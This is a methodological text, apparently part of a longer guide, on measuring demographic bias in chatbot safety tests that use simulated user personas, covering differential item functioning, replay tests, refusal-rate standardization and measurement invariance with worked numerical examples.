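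A test of the label effect should change only the group label, so any shift in income is an artifact. A test of the total gap should use simulated groups that differ as much as the real groups do, so only the excess or shortfall is an artifact. Suppose a chatbot's safety score is ten points lower for low-income users, regardless of race. Among its real users, 30% of the focal group and 20% of the reference group have low incomes, but in the simulation the shares are 60% and 20%. The simulated gap is four points, the real gap is one, and the label effect is zero. A tester who reports the simulated gap would overstate the total gap by three points or the label effect by four, depending on which one the test is meant to measure.

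Negative controls have to change accordingly. To check a simulation of the total gap, the tester should compare the traits the model fills in for each group with survey or census figures for that group, rather than expect the groups to match. Facts that the scenario fixes can still serve as ordinary controls. In VERA-MH, for example, the persona sets the level of suicide risk. If clinicians reading the conversations see that level less often when the persona is a man, the simulated user is playing the men less faithfully, regardless of how real men and women differ.

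The same reasoning applies to wording and topic. A model may be realistic when it writes more formally as a surgeon than as a cleaner, but it is probably exaggerating when it gives every Black persona a heavy dialect. It can also exaggerate group differences by steering one group's conversations toward a different subject. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* reports that a model's answers to two users differed more when their earlier conversations were on different topics, whether or not the users belonged to the same group.

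### How simulated groups compare with real ones

Judging whether a simulation exaggerates requires data from people. *Plausible but Not Valid* uses a workplace survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The researchers gave 37 models profiles with 11 fields and had them answer the survey's 68 questions in place of the real respondents. They then changed only one field of a profile and ran the survey again. The table gives the average shift over 12 scales, in standard deviations of the human answers.

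| Field changed | Shift in the models | Difference between people |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | none detected |

The role and education shifts nearly always went in the same direction as the human differences and were roughly the same size. The human figure for education is weak, because only 15 respondents had stopped at secondary education, and none of the 12 differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

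The match in size is also less reassuring because the two columns measure different things. The human column compares all managers with all other employees, who may also differ in age, length of service and sector. The model column shows what happens when the role changes and those fields stay the same. If those fields account for part of the human difference, a model that reproduces the full difference when only the role changes overstates the role's effect. The researchers note that changing education may alter several implied traits at once.

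The models shifted their answers by gender, although the human data showed no gender difference on any scale. The sample could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45, so it could not rule out a true difference of 0.06. But the models' shifts matched the direction of the human estimates only half the time, so there is no sign that the models had picked up a small real effect.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found much larger distortions. They had four models play people with given demographics and answer questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Then they calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them. An η² of 0 means that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, and an η² of 1 means that the group determines the answer.

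Political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models. The gaps between simulated groups were also too wide. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the human gap on the US survey and 2.5 times on the international one. On whether government should provide for everyone, people with different levels of education differed by less than five points, while the simulated groups differed by 74. For 28% of the combinations of question and demographic trait in the international survey, Sonnet produced a gap of at least 25 points where the human gap was at most ten. Larger models did no better than smaller ones and often did worse.

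The two studies seem to disagree about whether models exaggerate group differences. The questions explain some of this, because political views and national values invite stereotypes more than workplace surveys do. The choice of measure may explain more. Chen and colleagues used measures that depend on how much people vary within a group, and simulated respondents tend to vary too little. Suppose two groups' average answers are half a point apart. If the standard deviation within each group falls from one point to a quarter of a point, η² rises from about 6% to 50%, even though the averages stay the same. With normally distributed answers, the gap between the groups in the share of people above the midpoint of the two averages also grows, from about 20 percentage points to about 68.

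A simulation can get the average difference between groups right and still produce groups that hardly overlap. In a safety test, if every less educated persona is confused about medication and no educated one is, a chatbot that handles confused users badly will show a far wider gap than it would with real users. Both studies deal with survey answers, though, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to models prompted with demographics. Whether simulated answers have the same factor structure as human ones is a separate question of measurement invariance.

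### Simulated and real conversations

A simulated user can also hide a gap between groups in conversation. *Lost in Simulation* had people in four countries carry out retail tasks, such as returning an order, with an AI agent. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was about 19 points, though that comparison included only 22 AAVE speakers.

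The simulated user in this study had no demographic persona. The researchers chose tasks so that the agent's success rates with this user were evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, which made the average 50%. That is almost exactly the agent's success rate with speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 points higher than its rate with speakers of AAVE. A developer who relied on this simulated user would have had a fairly good estimate for Standard American English speakers and no sign that the agent did worse with AAVE speakers. The study did not test whether an AAVE persona would have revealed the gap.

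This may be partly because simulated users are easier to work with. In a sample of failed conversations, the researchers attributed 62% of the failures with real users to the user alone, but 40% of those with simulated users. If people in one group more often leave out details or misread instructions written in another dialect, a simulated user that follows its instructions closely will not reproduce those failures.

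Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, measured how simulated users differ from real ones. They took about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, in 16 areas such as health and job applications, and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. They compared the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions, including the user's goals, feedback, emotions, self-disclosure and spelling. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while models prompted to play users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves, which gives a chatbot more information to use.

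One simulator, UserLM, came closer to real users on most dimensions because its developers had trained it on real users' messages. Some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data, which gave it an advantage. Liu and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, so their results do not show whether a simulator is less realistic for some groups than for others. A tester with real conversations from each group could run the same comparison for each one.

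### Details written by a model

Many testers ask a language model to expand a short persona into a fuller biography. The biography states traits that the short persona left open, but the model writing it can introduce its own errors before any conversation begins, a problem called persona-generation bias.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open models and used them to simulate US elections and opinion polls. The simplest personas contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data without any model. A model added facts such as income and occupation in the second version, added opinions and habits in the third, and wrote a free description in the fourth. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and simulated the votes, the census-only personas came closest to the real result of the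 2024 election. The simulated vote moved further left as the model added more, until the Democratic candidate won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also drifted left, and the drift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another simulated the votes.

This leftward shift would distort a subgroup gap only if it were stronger for some groups than for others. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models do write different groups differently. They compared 1,512 personas from three models with the self-descriptions of 126 people who had answered the same questions. The models often used words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela" for people of color, even when the prompt also gave an occupation, a nationality and a relationship status. People of every group mostly wrote about work, family and daily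 life. Part of that contrast comes from the set-up, because the prompts stated the persona's race and the questions put to people did not. But the prompts for White personas also stated race, and the models gave those personas plainer words such as "town" and "hiking".

If a tester uses such biographies, the simulated Black user may bring up ancestors and hardship while the simulated White user asks the same chatbot about a weekend walk. More detail can also make the conversation less natural. Liu and colleagues compared a generic "human user" with personas written for each task, such as a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes. In all three models, self-disclosure was less like that of real users with the detailed personas than with the generic one. With GPT-5.2, the distance from real users grew from 58.0 to 91.5, where 0 is a perfect match.

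The repair for user drift carries a similar risk. It gives both conditions the same added traits, but these also come from a model and may not be typical of the population. Lin and colleagues found that with Gemma 4 31B the overall mix of some traits changed over the rounds. A tester comparing subgroups can draw the extra traits from survey records of real people in each group, while one measuring the effect of a group label can give both groups the same set.

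### The replay test

A tester can also study the label effect with a replay test, which records the simulated user's messages once and sends them to the tested model under each group label. Because the messages no longer differ between groups, any gap beyond chance must come from the tested model's reaction to the label or from the judge.

Comparing the replay with live conversations shows how much the simulated user contributed to the gap. Suppose a chatbot's safety score is nine points lower for the focal group when the simulated user writes new messages for each persona, but only three points lower in the replay, where the messages are the same for every persona. About six of the nine points then depend on differences in the messages. Those six points are an artifact if the tester wants to measure the effect of the persona label alone. If the tester wants to measure the total gap between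 groups, some of the six may reflect a real disparity, and the tester needs conversations with real users to find out how many.

When a conversation has only one user message, replaying it is an ordinary fixed-prompt test, and the result depends on the persona cue. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, for example, put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each task.

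Longer conversations are harder to control, because a user's second message normally responds to the chatbot's first reply. One solution is to freeze the whole transcript, including the chatbot's recorded replies, and score only the next response. Every persona label then has the same history, but the test covers one response at a time, and the recorded replies may not be what the model would have written for that user.

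The alternative is to replay only the user's messages and let the tested model write its own replies. This works if the messages make sense whatever the model answers. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) used a five-turn script for another purpose, but its rules suit a replay test. A model wrote turns two to five before seeing any reply. Each follow-up had to stand on its own and could not assume that the chatbot had agreed or raised a certain point, or add facts that would change the right answer. The resulting conversation is stiff. If the chatbot asks whether the user has a plan for suicide, a scripted user cannot answer, so scripts are a poor test of how a chatbot follows up.

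A live simulated user can respond to the assistant's replies, and *PersonaChatBench* (2026) instructs its simulator to do so instead of following a script. It also has a neutral condition, in which the simulator is given the facts of the task but no persona, and may not invent a personality. This condition is a sensible source of messages to record, because messages written for one group's persona may carry stereotypes about that group into every replay.

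Recording matters even when the persona stays the same, because the tested model influences what a live user writes. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same model played users with the same goals in conversations with different chatbots. A classifier that saw only the user's messages had to identify which of two chatbots the user was talking to. With one message it was right about half the time, as expected by chance, and with two or more it was right 51.3–55.4% of the time on average. The effect is small, but it shows that the chatbot's behavior influences the user's later messages.

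A replay blocks this feedback, which is not always desirable. If a chatbot is curt with one group, real users may give up or say less, and the conversation may get worse. The replay captures the first curt answer but not these consequences. It estimates the label's effect on responses to a given set of messages, and the effect over a whole conversation could be larger or smaller.

Recorded messages can also reveal the user's group. If a speaker who mentions her daughter's quinceañera is labeled Korean, the model may react to the mismatch. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a related test that removes markers of identity and status from a conversation but keeps every fact relevant to the task. The test compares the new response with the old one, across many such pairs, to measure any effect. Some markers are also relevant facts, such as a patient's age in a question about medication,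 so a tester has to keep them and choose labels that fit them.

Real conversations can also supply the recordings. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* came close to this with chat histories grouped into sets of four, one each from a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. In one of its two datasets, all four histories began with the same prompt. This keeps the wording of real people, but the histories differ after the first message, so the comparison reflects differences between the conversations as well as between the groups. To isolate the label's effect, a tester would have to run each history under every label. Using histories from both groups would also show whether the label has the same effect on messages that the focal group writes.

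## Comparing like with like: differential item functioning

When a simulated user writes new messages for each persona instead of replaying recorded ones, the tester has to find comparable conversations afterwards. Exam providers have done something similar for decades. They group students by overall ability, then check whether students of equal ability but different gender or race do equally well on each question. If they don't, the question has differential item functioning (DIF).

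Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, explain how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American exam provider, looks for DIF. They first distinguish DIF from impact, which is a difference between the groups in the ability being tested. Impact can produce a large gap even on a question that works well.

### A gap without DIF

Suppose a chatbot has 800 conversations with simulated users, and a judge scores each one on a rubric of yes-or-no questions. One question, the item in this example, is whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The tester sorts the conversations into a low and a high stratum by their scores on the rest of the rubric. The table shows how many conversations passed the item.

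| Stratum | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| High | 270 of 300 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| All | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The raw pass rates differ by 20 points but are identical within each stratum, so the item has no DIF. The gap arises because three quarters of the reference group's conversations are in the high stratum and three quarters of the focal group's are in the low one.

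This result would clear an exam question of suspected bias, but it doesn't clear a chatbot in a persona test. The trait here is the quality of the chatbot's conduct, so impact means that the chatbot handled the focal group's conversations worse in general. That may be the disparity the tester was looking for, or it may come from a simulated user that made one group's conversations harder. The DIF analysis shows only that the question about suicidal thoughts follows the same pattern as the rest of the rubric.

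### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Now suppose another test gives these counts:

| Stratum | Reference group: pass / fail | Focal group: pass / fail | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75 / 75 | 50 / 100 | 50% and 33% |
| High | 90 / 10 | 90 / 20 | 90% and 82% |

Here the chatbot passes less often with the focal group even when it does equally well on the rest of the rubric. In the low stratum, the odds of a pass are 75/75 = 1 for the reference group and 50/100 = 0.5 for the focal group, a ratio of 2. In the high stratum, the odds are 9 and 4.5, again a ratio of 2.

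Real data rarely give the same ratio in every stratum, so ETS combines the strata with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. In each stratum, let A and B be the reference group's passes and fails, C and D the focal group's passes and fails, and N the total. The common odds ratio is:

α = Σ (A × D / N) ÷ Σ (B × C / N)

For the table above, the top sum is 75 × 100 / 300 + 90 × 20 / 210 = 33.57, and the bottom sum is 75 × 50 / 300 + 10 × 90 / 210 = 16.79, so α = 2. ETS then converts the odds ratio to its own scale for item difficulty, called delta:

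MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(α)

The result is −1.63. A negative value means that the item favors the reference group. ETS sorts items into three classes by this value, as Maeda and Lu (2025) explain in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*:

- A (negligible): the absolute value is below 1, or is not significantly different from 0.
- B (intermediate): the absolute value is at least 1 and significantly different from 0, but it is either below 1.5 or not significantly greater than 1.
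- C (large): the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

A delta of 1, the border between A and B, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, and a delta of 1.5, the border between B and C, corresponds to about 1.9. If the reference group passes an item half the time, comparable focal cases would pass it about 39% of the time at the A/B border and about 35% of the time at the B/C border.

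The item in the table is a B, although it looks like a C. Its standard error is 0.49, so −1.63 is more than three standard errors from 0 but only 1.3 from −1. With twice as many conversations and the same pass rates, it would be a C. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for class C often misses DIF even in large samples. For a tester with a few hundred conversations, the absence of C items is therefore not evidence that the rubric works the same way for every group.

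Odds ratios are hard to picture, so ETS uses a second method, standardization, to describe the size of the DIF. It takes the difference in pass rates in each stratum and weights it by the share of the focal group in that stratum:

standardized difference = Σ (focal share in stratum) × (focal pass rate − reference pass rate)

In the example, the standardized gap is (150/260) × (−16.7) + (110/260) × (−8.2) = −13.1 percentage points. The raw gap is a little smaller, at 12.2 points, because the focal group had slightly more of its conversations in the high stratum. In the first example, standardization reduces a raw gap of 20 points to zero.

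Many safety rubrics, such as VERA-MH's, have more than two grades. For such items, Maeda and Lu compare average grades within each stratum instead of pass rates, then divide the standardized difference by the standard deviation of the grades. If the difference is significant, an item is classed as B when the result is at least 0.17 and as C when it is at least 0.25.

### Logistic regression and non-uniform DIF

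The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is designed to detect DIF that runs in the same direction in every stratum, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. It can miss an item that favors one group at low levels of the trait and the other at high levels. Suppose each stratum has 100 conversations from each group. From the low stratum to the high one, the pass rate rises from 20% to 80% for the reference group but only from 40% to 60% for the focal group. The groups differ by 20 points in both strata, but in opposite directions, so the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1.

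Logistic regression can detect this non-uniform DIF. It predicts the logit of a pass from the matching score θ, the group G (0 for reference, 1 for focal) and the product of the two:

logit P(pass) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

The tester starts with θ alone, then adds the group, then the product, and checks at each step whether the prediction improves significantly. If only β₂ differs from zero, the item is harder for one group by the same number of logits at every level, which is uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the size or direction of the difference depends on the level. With the strata coded as −1 and +1, the example gives β₂ = 0 and β₃ = −0.98, so the regression detects a strong effect that the odds ratio does not show.

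Non-uniform DIF is plausible in a chatbot. A safety script might give every user who mentions suicide a hotline number, even when the rest of the conversation is poor. The chatbot might ask about a plan, however, only in the better conversations with the reference group. An item that combined the two behaviors could favor the focal group in poor conversations and the reference group in good ones.

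A persona test can also have so many runs that tiny differences become statistically significant. The tester then needs a minimum effect size for the regression, just as the ETS classes require one for the odds ratio.

### Item response models

Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression usually match on an observed score, such as the number of rubric questions passed. Item response models instead treat the trait as unobserved and estimate it together with the properties of the items. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a respondent with trait level θ passes an item is:

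P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the trait level at which the respondent has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination a measures how steeply that chance rises with the trait. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination, and a three-parameter model adds a minimum pass rate for items that respondents can guess.

A tester can fit the item separately in each group and compare the parameters. A difference in b alone is uniform DIF, and a difference in a is non-uniform DIF. If a = 1 in both groups and b is 0 logits for the reference group and 1 logit for the focal group, respondents with θ = 0 pass 50% of the time in the reference group and 27% in the focal group. The comparison makes sense only if both groups' parameters are on the same scale, which requires anchors (items that work the same way in both groups).

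The choice among these methods depends mostly on the data. Mantel-Haenszel suits a test with a modest number of runs, a few strata and no particular reason to expect non-uniform DIF. Its original form needs complete data, according to Winsteps' *DIF*, a page in the manual for a psychometric program, so it is awkward to use with rubrics that allow "not relevant" as a rating. Logistic regression suits cases where the matching score is continuous or the tester also wants to adjust for another variable, such as the user's level of suicide risk. Item response models are the best choice when different conversations receive different items, but they make more assumptions and need more data. Even standard DIF analyses need hundreds of examinees per group for each item, if not thousands, according to Maeda and Lu.

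### What takes the place of the student

A persona test has no obvious counterpart to the student who answers exam questions. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats every AI evaluation as a table whose rows are AI systems and whose columns are test items, with each cell recording how one system did on one item. A persona test also involves users, so its rows can represent something other than AI systems.

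| Respondent | Items | Trait matched on |
|---|---|---|
| A model, tested under one persona | Test prompts | How safely the model behaves under that persona |
| A simulated user | Questions in a questionnaire | A trait of the user, such as depression |
| A conversation | Questions on the scoring rubric | How well the chatbot behaved in that conversation |

When the respondents are models, the tester runs many models under each persona and looks for prompts that are unusually hard for models to handle with one group. This can reveal a faulty prompt or a widespread weakness, but it shows little about any particular chatbot. When the respondents are simulated users, the analysis tests how the simulator portrays a group and doesn't require a chatbot. Only the last row fits the common situation of a tester who has one chatbot and many conversations.

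When the respondents are conversations, the tester still has to choose what to match on, and the choice changes what the result means. In the earlier VERA-MH example, the women included more high-risk personas than the men did. Matching on suicide risk removes that imbalance and leaves any difference in how the chatbot treated women and men with the same risk. Matching on the chatbot's overall rubric score would remove most of that difference too, because it compares conversations in which the chatbot behaved equally well. The remaining difference would be specific to one rubric question. The tester should therefore match on features of the scenario to measure a subgroup gap, and on the rubric score to check the rubric itself.

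A difference on one item cannot be identified as DIF unless the groups being compared are matched on the underlying trait. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English. It explicitly does not treat the shifts as conventional DIF, because the analysis does not adjust for an underlying trait.

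### False DIF from a noisy matching score

A matching score with few items will put some conversations in the wrong stratum. If the groups also differ in the trait being measured, these mistakes can make DIF appear where there is none. VERA-MH, for example, rates five dimensions, so a tester who tests one for DIF has at most four left to match on.

The first worked example shows how large the effect can be. Its item has no DIF, because both groups have true pass rates of 50% in the low stratum and 90% in the high one. Suppose the matching score puts a random 20% of each stratum's conversations in the other stratum. The reference group has 300 good conversations and 100 poor ones, so its measured low stratum contains 60 misplaced good conversations and 80 poor ones. The focal group's measured low stratum contains 20 misplaced good conversations and 240 poor ones.

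| Measured stratum | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 94 of 140 (67%) | 138 of 260 (53%) |
| High | 226 of 260 (87%) | 102 of 140 (73%) |

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is now 2.04 and the delta value −1.68, slightly larger than in the example with real DIF. A longer rubric reduces the problem because it measures the trait more accurately. An item response model that estimates each group's trait distribution together with the items also reduces it, because the model allows for uncertainty in each conversation's trait level.

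Items with DIF can also distort the matching score. The usual remedy is to remove the flagged items from the score and repeat the analysis. Zwick found that this improves detection when most of the DIF favors one group, but can worsen it when the DIF is balanced between the groups. Zwick recommends removing the flagged items if the tester doesn't know which pattern to expect.

### Few models and repeated runs

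No published study seems to have applied DIF analysis to a persona-based safety test from start to finish. The closest work on a safety benchmark is *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, in which Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared developers rather than users. They used the scores of 81 models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of requests for harmful or copyrighted material. A model passed a prompt only if both language-model judges gave its response a perfect score. They then tested whether OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall tendency to refuse were equally likely to pass each prompt.

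The Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged 13 prompts, and logistic regression flagged 17. When Stewart and colleagues then matched the models separately on direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text, Mantel-Haenszel flagged one prompt and logistic regression flagged two. Most of the apparent DIF could therefore have come from combining different abilities into one score. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on what it memorized in training, so two models can have the same overall score and still differ on copyright.

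The narrower matching might also have hidden real differences. If one developer's models handle every cybercrime prompt badly, matching on the cybercrime score hides that weakness. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this. A few cybercrime prompts remained flagged even when they matched models within that category.

They also compared closed models with open-weight ones. The closed models passed 77.6% of the prompts on average and the open ones 50.7%, but neither method flagged any prompts. This looks like the first worked example in real data, a large impact with no detectable DIF.

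The groups were small, so the Mantel-Haenszel analysis could detect only large DIF. It divided 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of ability, or about seven and four models per band. If half the models in every band pass a prompt, the standard error of the log odds ratio is about 0.72. The odds ratio would have to be above four, as with pass rates of 50% and 20%, to differ significantly from 1 on a single prompt. Screening 398 prompts at once requires a stricter threshold, which Stewart and colleagues set by simulating 5,000 sets of results without DIF and recording the largest value in each.

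Scores on some benchmarks also vary too little for matching. Stewart and colleagues could not analyze three of their four sets of prompts item by item, because almost every model passed almost every prompt. The average pass rates on those three sets were between 92% and 94%.

Adding more models helps less than it seems, because models are less independent of one another than students from different schools. Models from the same developer share training data and methods, so ten of them passing the same prompt is weaker evidence than ten unrelated models doing so. Models from different developers can also be alike. *Plausible but Not Valid*, the audit of 37 models on a workplace survey, found their answers so similar that combining several models' outputs for a prompt adds much less variety than it appears to.

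A tester with a single chatbot can generate thousands of conversations, but repeated runs have the same weakness. Suppose the 510 conversations in the second worked example came from only 51 personas, with ten conversations each. Two conversations with the same persona tend to have similar results, because they share a backstory and a style of writing. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the variance of the estimate is larger than for independent conversations by a factor of about:

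1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The standard error of the delta value then rises from 0.49 to 0.93. The value is still −1.63, but it no longer differs significantly from zero, so the item drops from class B to class A. A tester who ignored the repetition would treat the item as an established case of DIF. Adding new personas would reduce the standard error, but running each existing persona another ten times would hardly change it.

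### Translated test questions

The largest DIF study with language models as respondents compares languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 open-weight models on two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school-level math problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 knowledge questions in each of seven languages. They asked whether translation makes some questions harder or easier than the language's overall difficulty would explain.

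They fitted a Rasch model for each language, which gave every question a difficulty in logits. To put English and another language on one scale, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across the languages as anchors. They then tested every remaining question for a shift in difficulty relative to English, correcting for the number of tests.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
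|---|---|---|
| Questions with significant DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

A shift of 1.14 logits is about 2.7 on the delta scale, far above ETS's minimum of 1.5 for its largest DIF class. In Maeda and Lu's collection of about 42,000 American school test items, only 6% had gender DIF of intermediate size or more. The percentages are not directly comparable, since Dhar and colleagues counted significant shifts of any size and the school items had been reviewed for fairness when they were written. Still, translation clearly affects these questions far more than gender affects a typical exam question.

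Swahili raises the MMLU average substantially. In Swahili, 69.1% of the questions had significant DIF, compared with between 21% and 27% in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese. Without Swahili, the average would be about 24%. Science and technology questions had the highest rate of any subject area, 45.1%, even though science questions kept their order of difficulty across languages better than other subjects did. Both can be true because questions can stay in roughly the same order while the differences in difficulty between them change.

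The significance tests probably overstate the certainty somewhat, because they treat the models as independent respondents, and a list of 100 small open-weight models is likely to include many closely related ones. A deeper difficulty is defining equal ability when the same model is much weaker in Swahili than in English. Dhar and colleagues say that classical matching is ill-defined for this reason, and they rely on the anchors instead. Their method therefore measures whether a question shifted relative to the anchors. If translation made every question, including the anchors, harder by the same amount, the analysis would show no DIF.

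A persona test could use the same design with personas in place of languages. The tester would run the same 100 models under each persona, estimate how hard each prompt was to handle safely, and look for prompts that were unusually hard under one persona. The results could help a tester choose prompts for evaluating a single chatbot, but that chatbot would still have to be measured separately.

### Simulated people and a depression scale

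*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude to simulate people with different demographics. The models filled in the CES-D, a widely used depression questionnaire, as these personas. The researchers then tested each question for DIF with a generalized partial credit model, an item response model for questions with ordered answer options.

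In people, the best-known example of gender DIF on this questionnaire is the question about crying spells. Women report them more often than equally depressed men do, so the question makes women look slightly more depressed than they are. The simulated respondents also showed gender DIF, but in a different pattern. The researchers' analysis of the questions suggested that this DIF may have come more from sampling variation than from the wording.

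If that is right, repeating the study would probably flag some different questions. Either way, a developer should not use simulated personas instead of people to find out which questions on a scale are unfair to women, because the developer could remove a question that works well for real women and keep one that doesn't.

A mismatch like this could also exaggerate a gender gap in a chatbot test. Suppose the model portrays depressed women as sad and equally depressed men as sleeping badly, and does so more consistently than real women and men show this difference. Matching the simulated women and men on total depression score would not reveal the problem, because their totals are the same. The tester would have to compare their individual symptoms with those that real patients report. The study included no conversations, so it does not establish how often this happens.

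### Adjusting refusal rates for toxic prompts

Standardization also helps when the mix of prompts differs between groups. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined how often 21 open-weight models refused prompts that mention different demographic groups. In the benchmarks it used, some groups appear in toxic prompts more often than others. A model that refuses toxic prompts more often than other prompts will therefore refuse prompts about those groups more often, even if the group mentioned has no effect on its refusals.

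To correct for this, they calculate a refusal rate for each group separately for benign and toxic prompts, and weight the two rates by the shares of benign and toxic prompts in the whole benchmark:

adjusted rate = (rate on benign prompts × benign share) + (rate on toxic prompts × toxic share)

Suppose a model refuses 5% of benign prompts and 25% of toxic ones, whichever group they mention, and half of the benchmark's prompts are toxic. If 70% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 30% of the prompts about another are, the raw refusal rates are 19% and 11%. Weighting toxic and benign prompts equally for each group, to match the whole benchmark, makes both rates 15% and removes the eight-point gap.

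Al Hasan and Biswas report the raw rate minus the adjusted rate, which they call the toxicity-adjusted refusal gap. It measures how much of a group's refusal rate comes from the mix of prompts, though the name is easy to misread as the unequal treatment that remains after the adjustment. In the example, it is +4 points for one group and −4 for the other, although the model treats them identically. The largest values Al Hasan and Biswas report are 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for the European model Teuken.

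Some differences remained among prompts of the same type. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of all benign prompts in ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about various groups, but 16.3% of the benign prompts about Jewish people. An uneven mix of toxic and benign prompts cannot explain this, because both figures exclude toxic prompts. But benign prompts about one group may still sound more like hate speech than those about another, so matching prompts on a finer scale of toxicity might shrink the difference.

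This method is related to DIF analysis, but it matches prompts on a property of their own, whereas DIF analysis matches respondents on a trait. Its groups are the ones the prompts mention, not the ones users belong to, but the same calculation would work for users. If simulated users in one group ask riskier questions than those in another, a tester can compute the chatbot's refusal rate for each group at each level of risk, then average those rates using the same weights for both groups.

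### Reviewing a flagged item

A DIF analysis identifies which items behave differently across groups, but not why. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. ETS gives the example of a math test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Students with the same total score are well matched on algebra but perhaps not on geometry, so the geometry questions may show DIF without being unfair. Maeda and Lu reach a similar conclusion from their school tests. They trained language models to predict DIF from an item's text and found that many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics the test was meant to cover.

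An exam provider that finds such an item can keep it or replace it, usually with plenty of alternatives to choose from. But a safety tester who removes it can erase the finding. Suppose a rubric has five questions. The chatbot does equally well with both groups on four of them, but asks focal-group users about suicidal thoughts 20 percentage points less often, so the average gap over the rubric is four points. A DIF analysis would probably flag the question about suicidal thoughts, and deleting it would bring the gap to zero even though the chatbot would still ask focal-group users about suicidal thoughts less often.

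The flag could also reflect a measurement artifact. Simulated users in the focal group may tend to mention suicidal thoughts before the chatbot asks, and the judge may mark the missing question as a failure. In that case, the rubric needs a rule for users who raise the subject themselves. The judge may also fail to recognize a question about suicide when the chatbot phrases it in the user's dialect.

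Chance may also explain a flagged difference. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the exam provider ACT, warns that when an analysis flags only about 5% of items, a sizable proportion of the flags could be false alarms. A sensible review therefore starts by checking whether the difference reappears in new conversations. If it does, reviewers can read conversations from both groups at the same level of overall quality and rescore the item without seeing the persona.

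The tester can also write several new scenarios that call for the same behavior. If the chatbot also asks focal-group users about suicide less often in those scenarios, and human reviewers agree with the judge, the gap reflects unequal treatment in one kind of situation. The tester should then keep the item and report its gap separately, because averaging over the whole rubric would reduce a 20-point difference to four points.

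## Measurement invariance and the bias that item comparisons miss

A DIF analysis can miss a bias that affects every item equally, such as a judge's general strictness toward one group. Tests of measurement invariance are more thorough than item-by-item comparisons because they check all the items together, including how closely they follow the trait and how noisy they are. But they can't detect such a bias either.

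### A model for each group

The tests start from a model of how a score arises, which the tester fits in each group:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

In a persona test, the trait might be how well the chatbot behaved in a conversation, and the score might be a judge's rating from 1 to 5 on one rubric question. The trait has no natural unit, so the tester can set the reference group's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The intercept is then the expected score when the trait is 0. The loading is the number of points the score rises when the trait rises by one standard deviation, and the error is everything else that affects the score.

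*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses this model with William Meredith's 1993 definition of measurement invariance. A measure is invariant if, at any given level of the trait, scores have the same distribution in every group. In a persona test, this means that once we know how well the chatbot behaved, the user's group gives no further information about the score.

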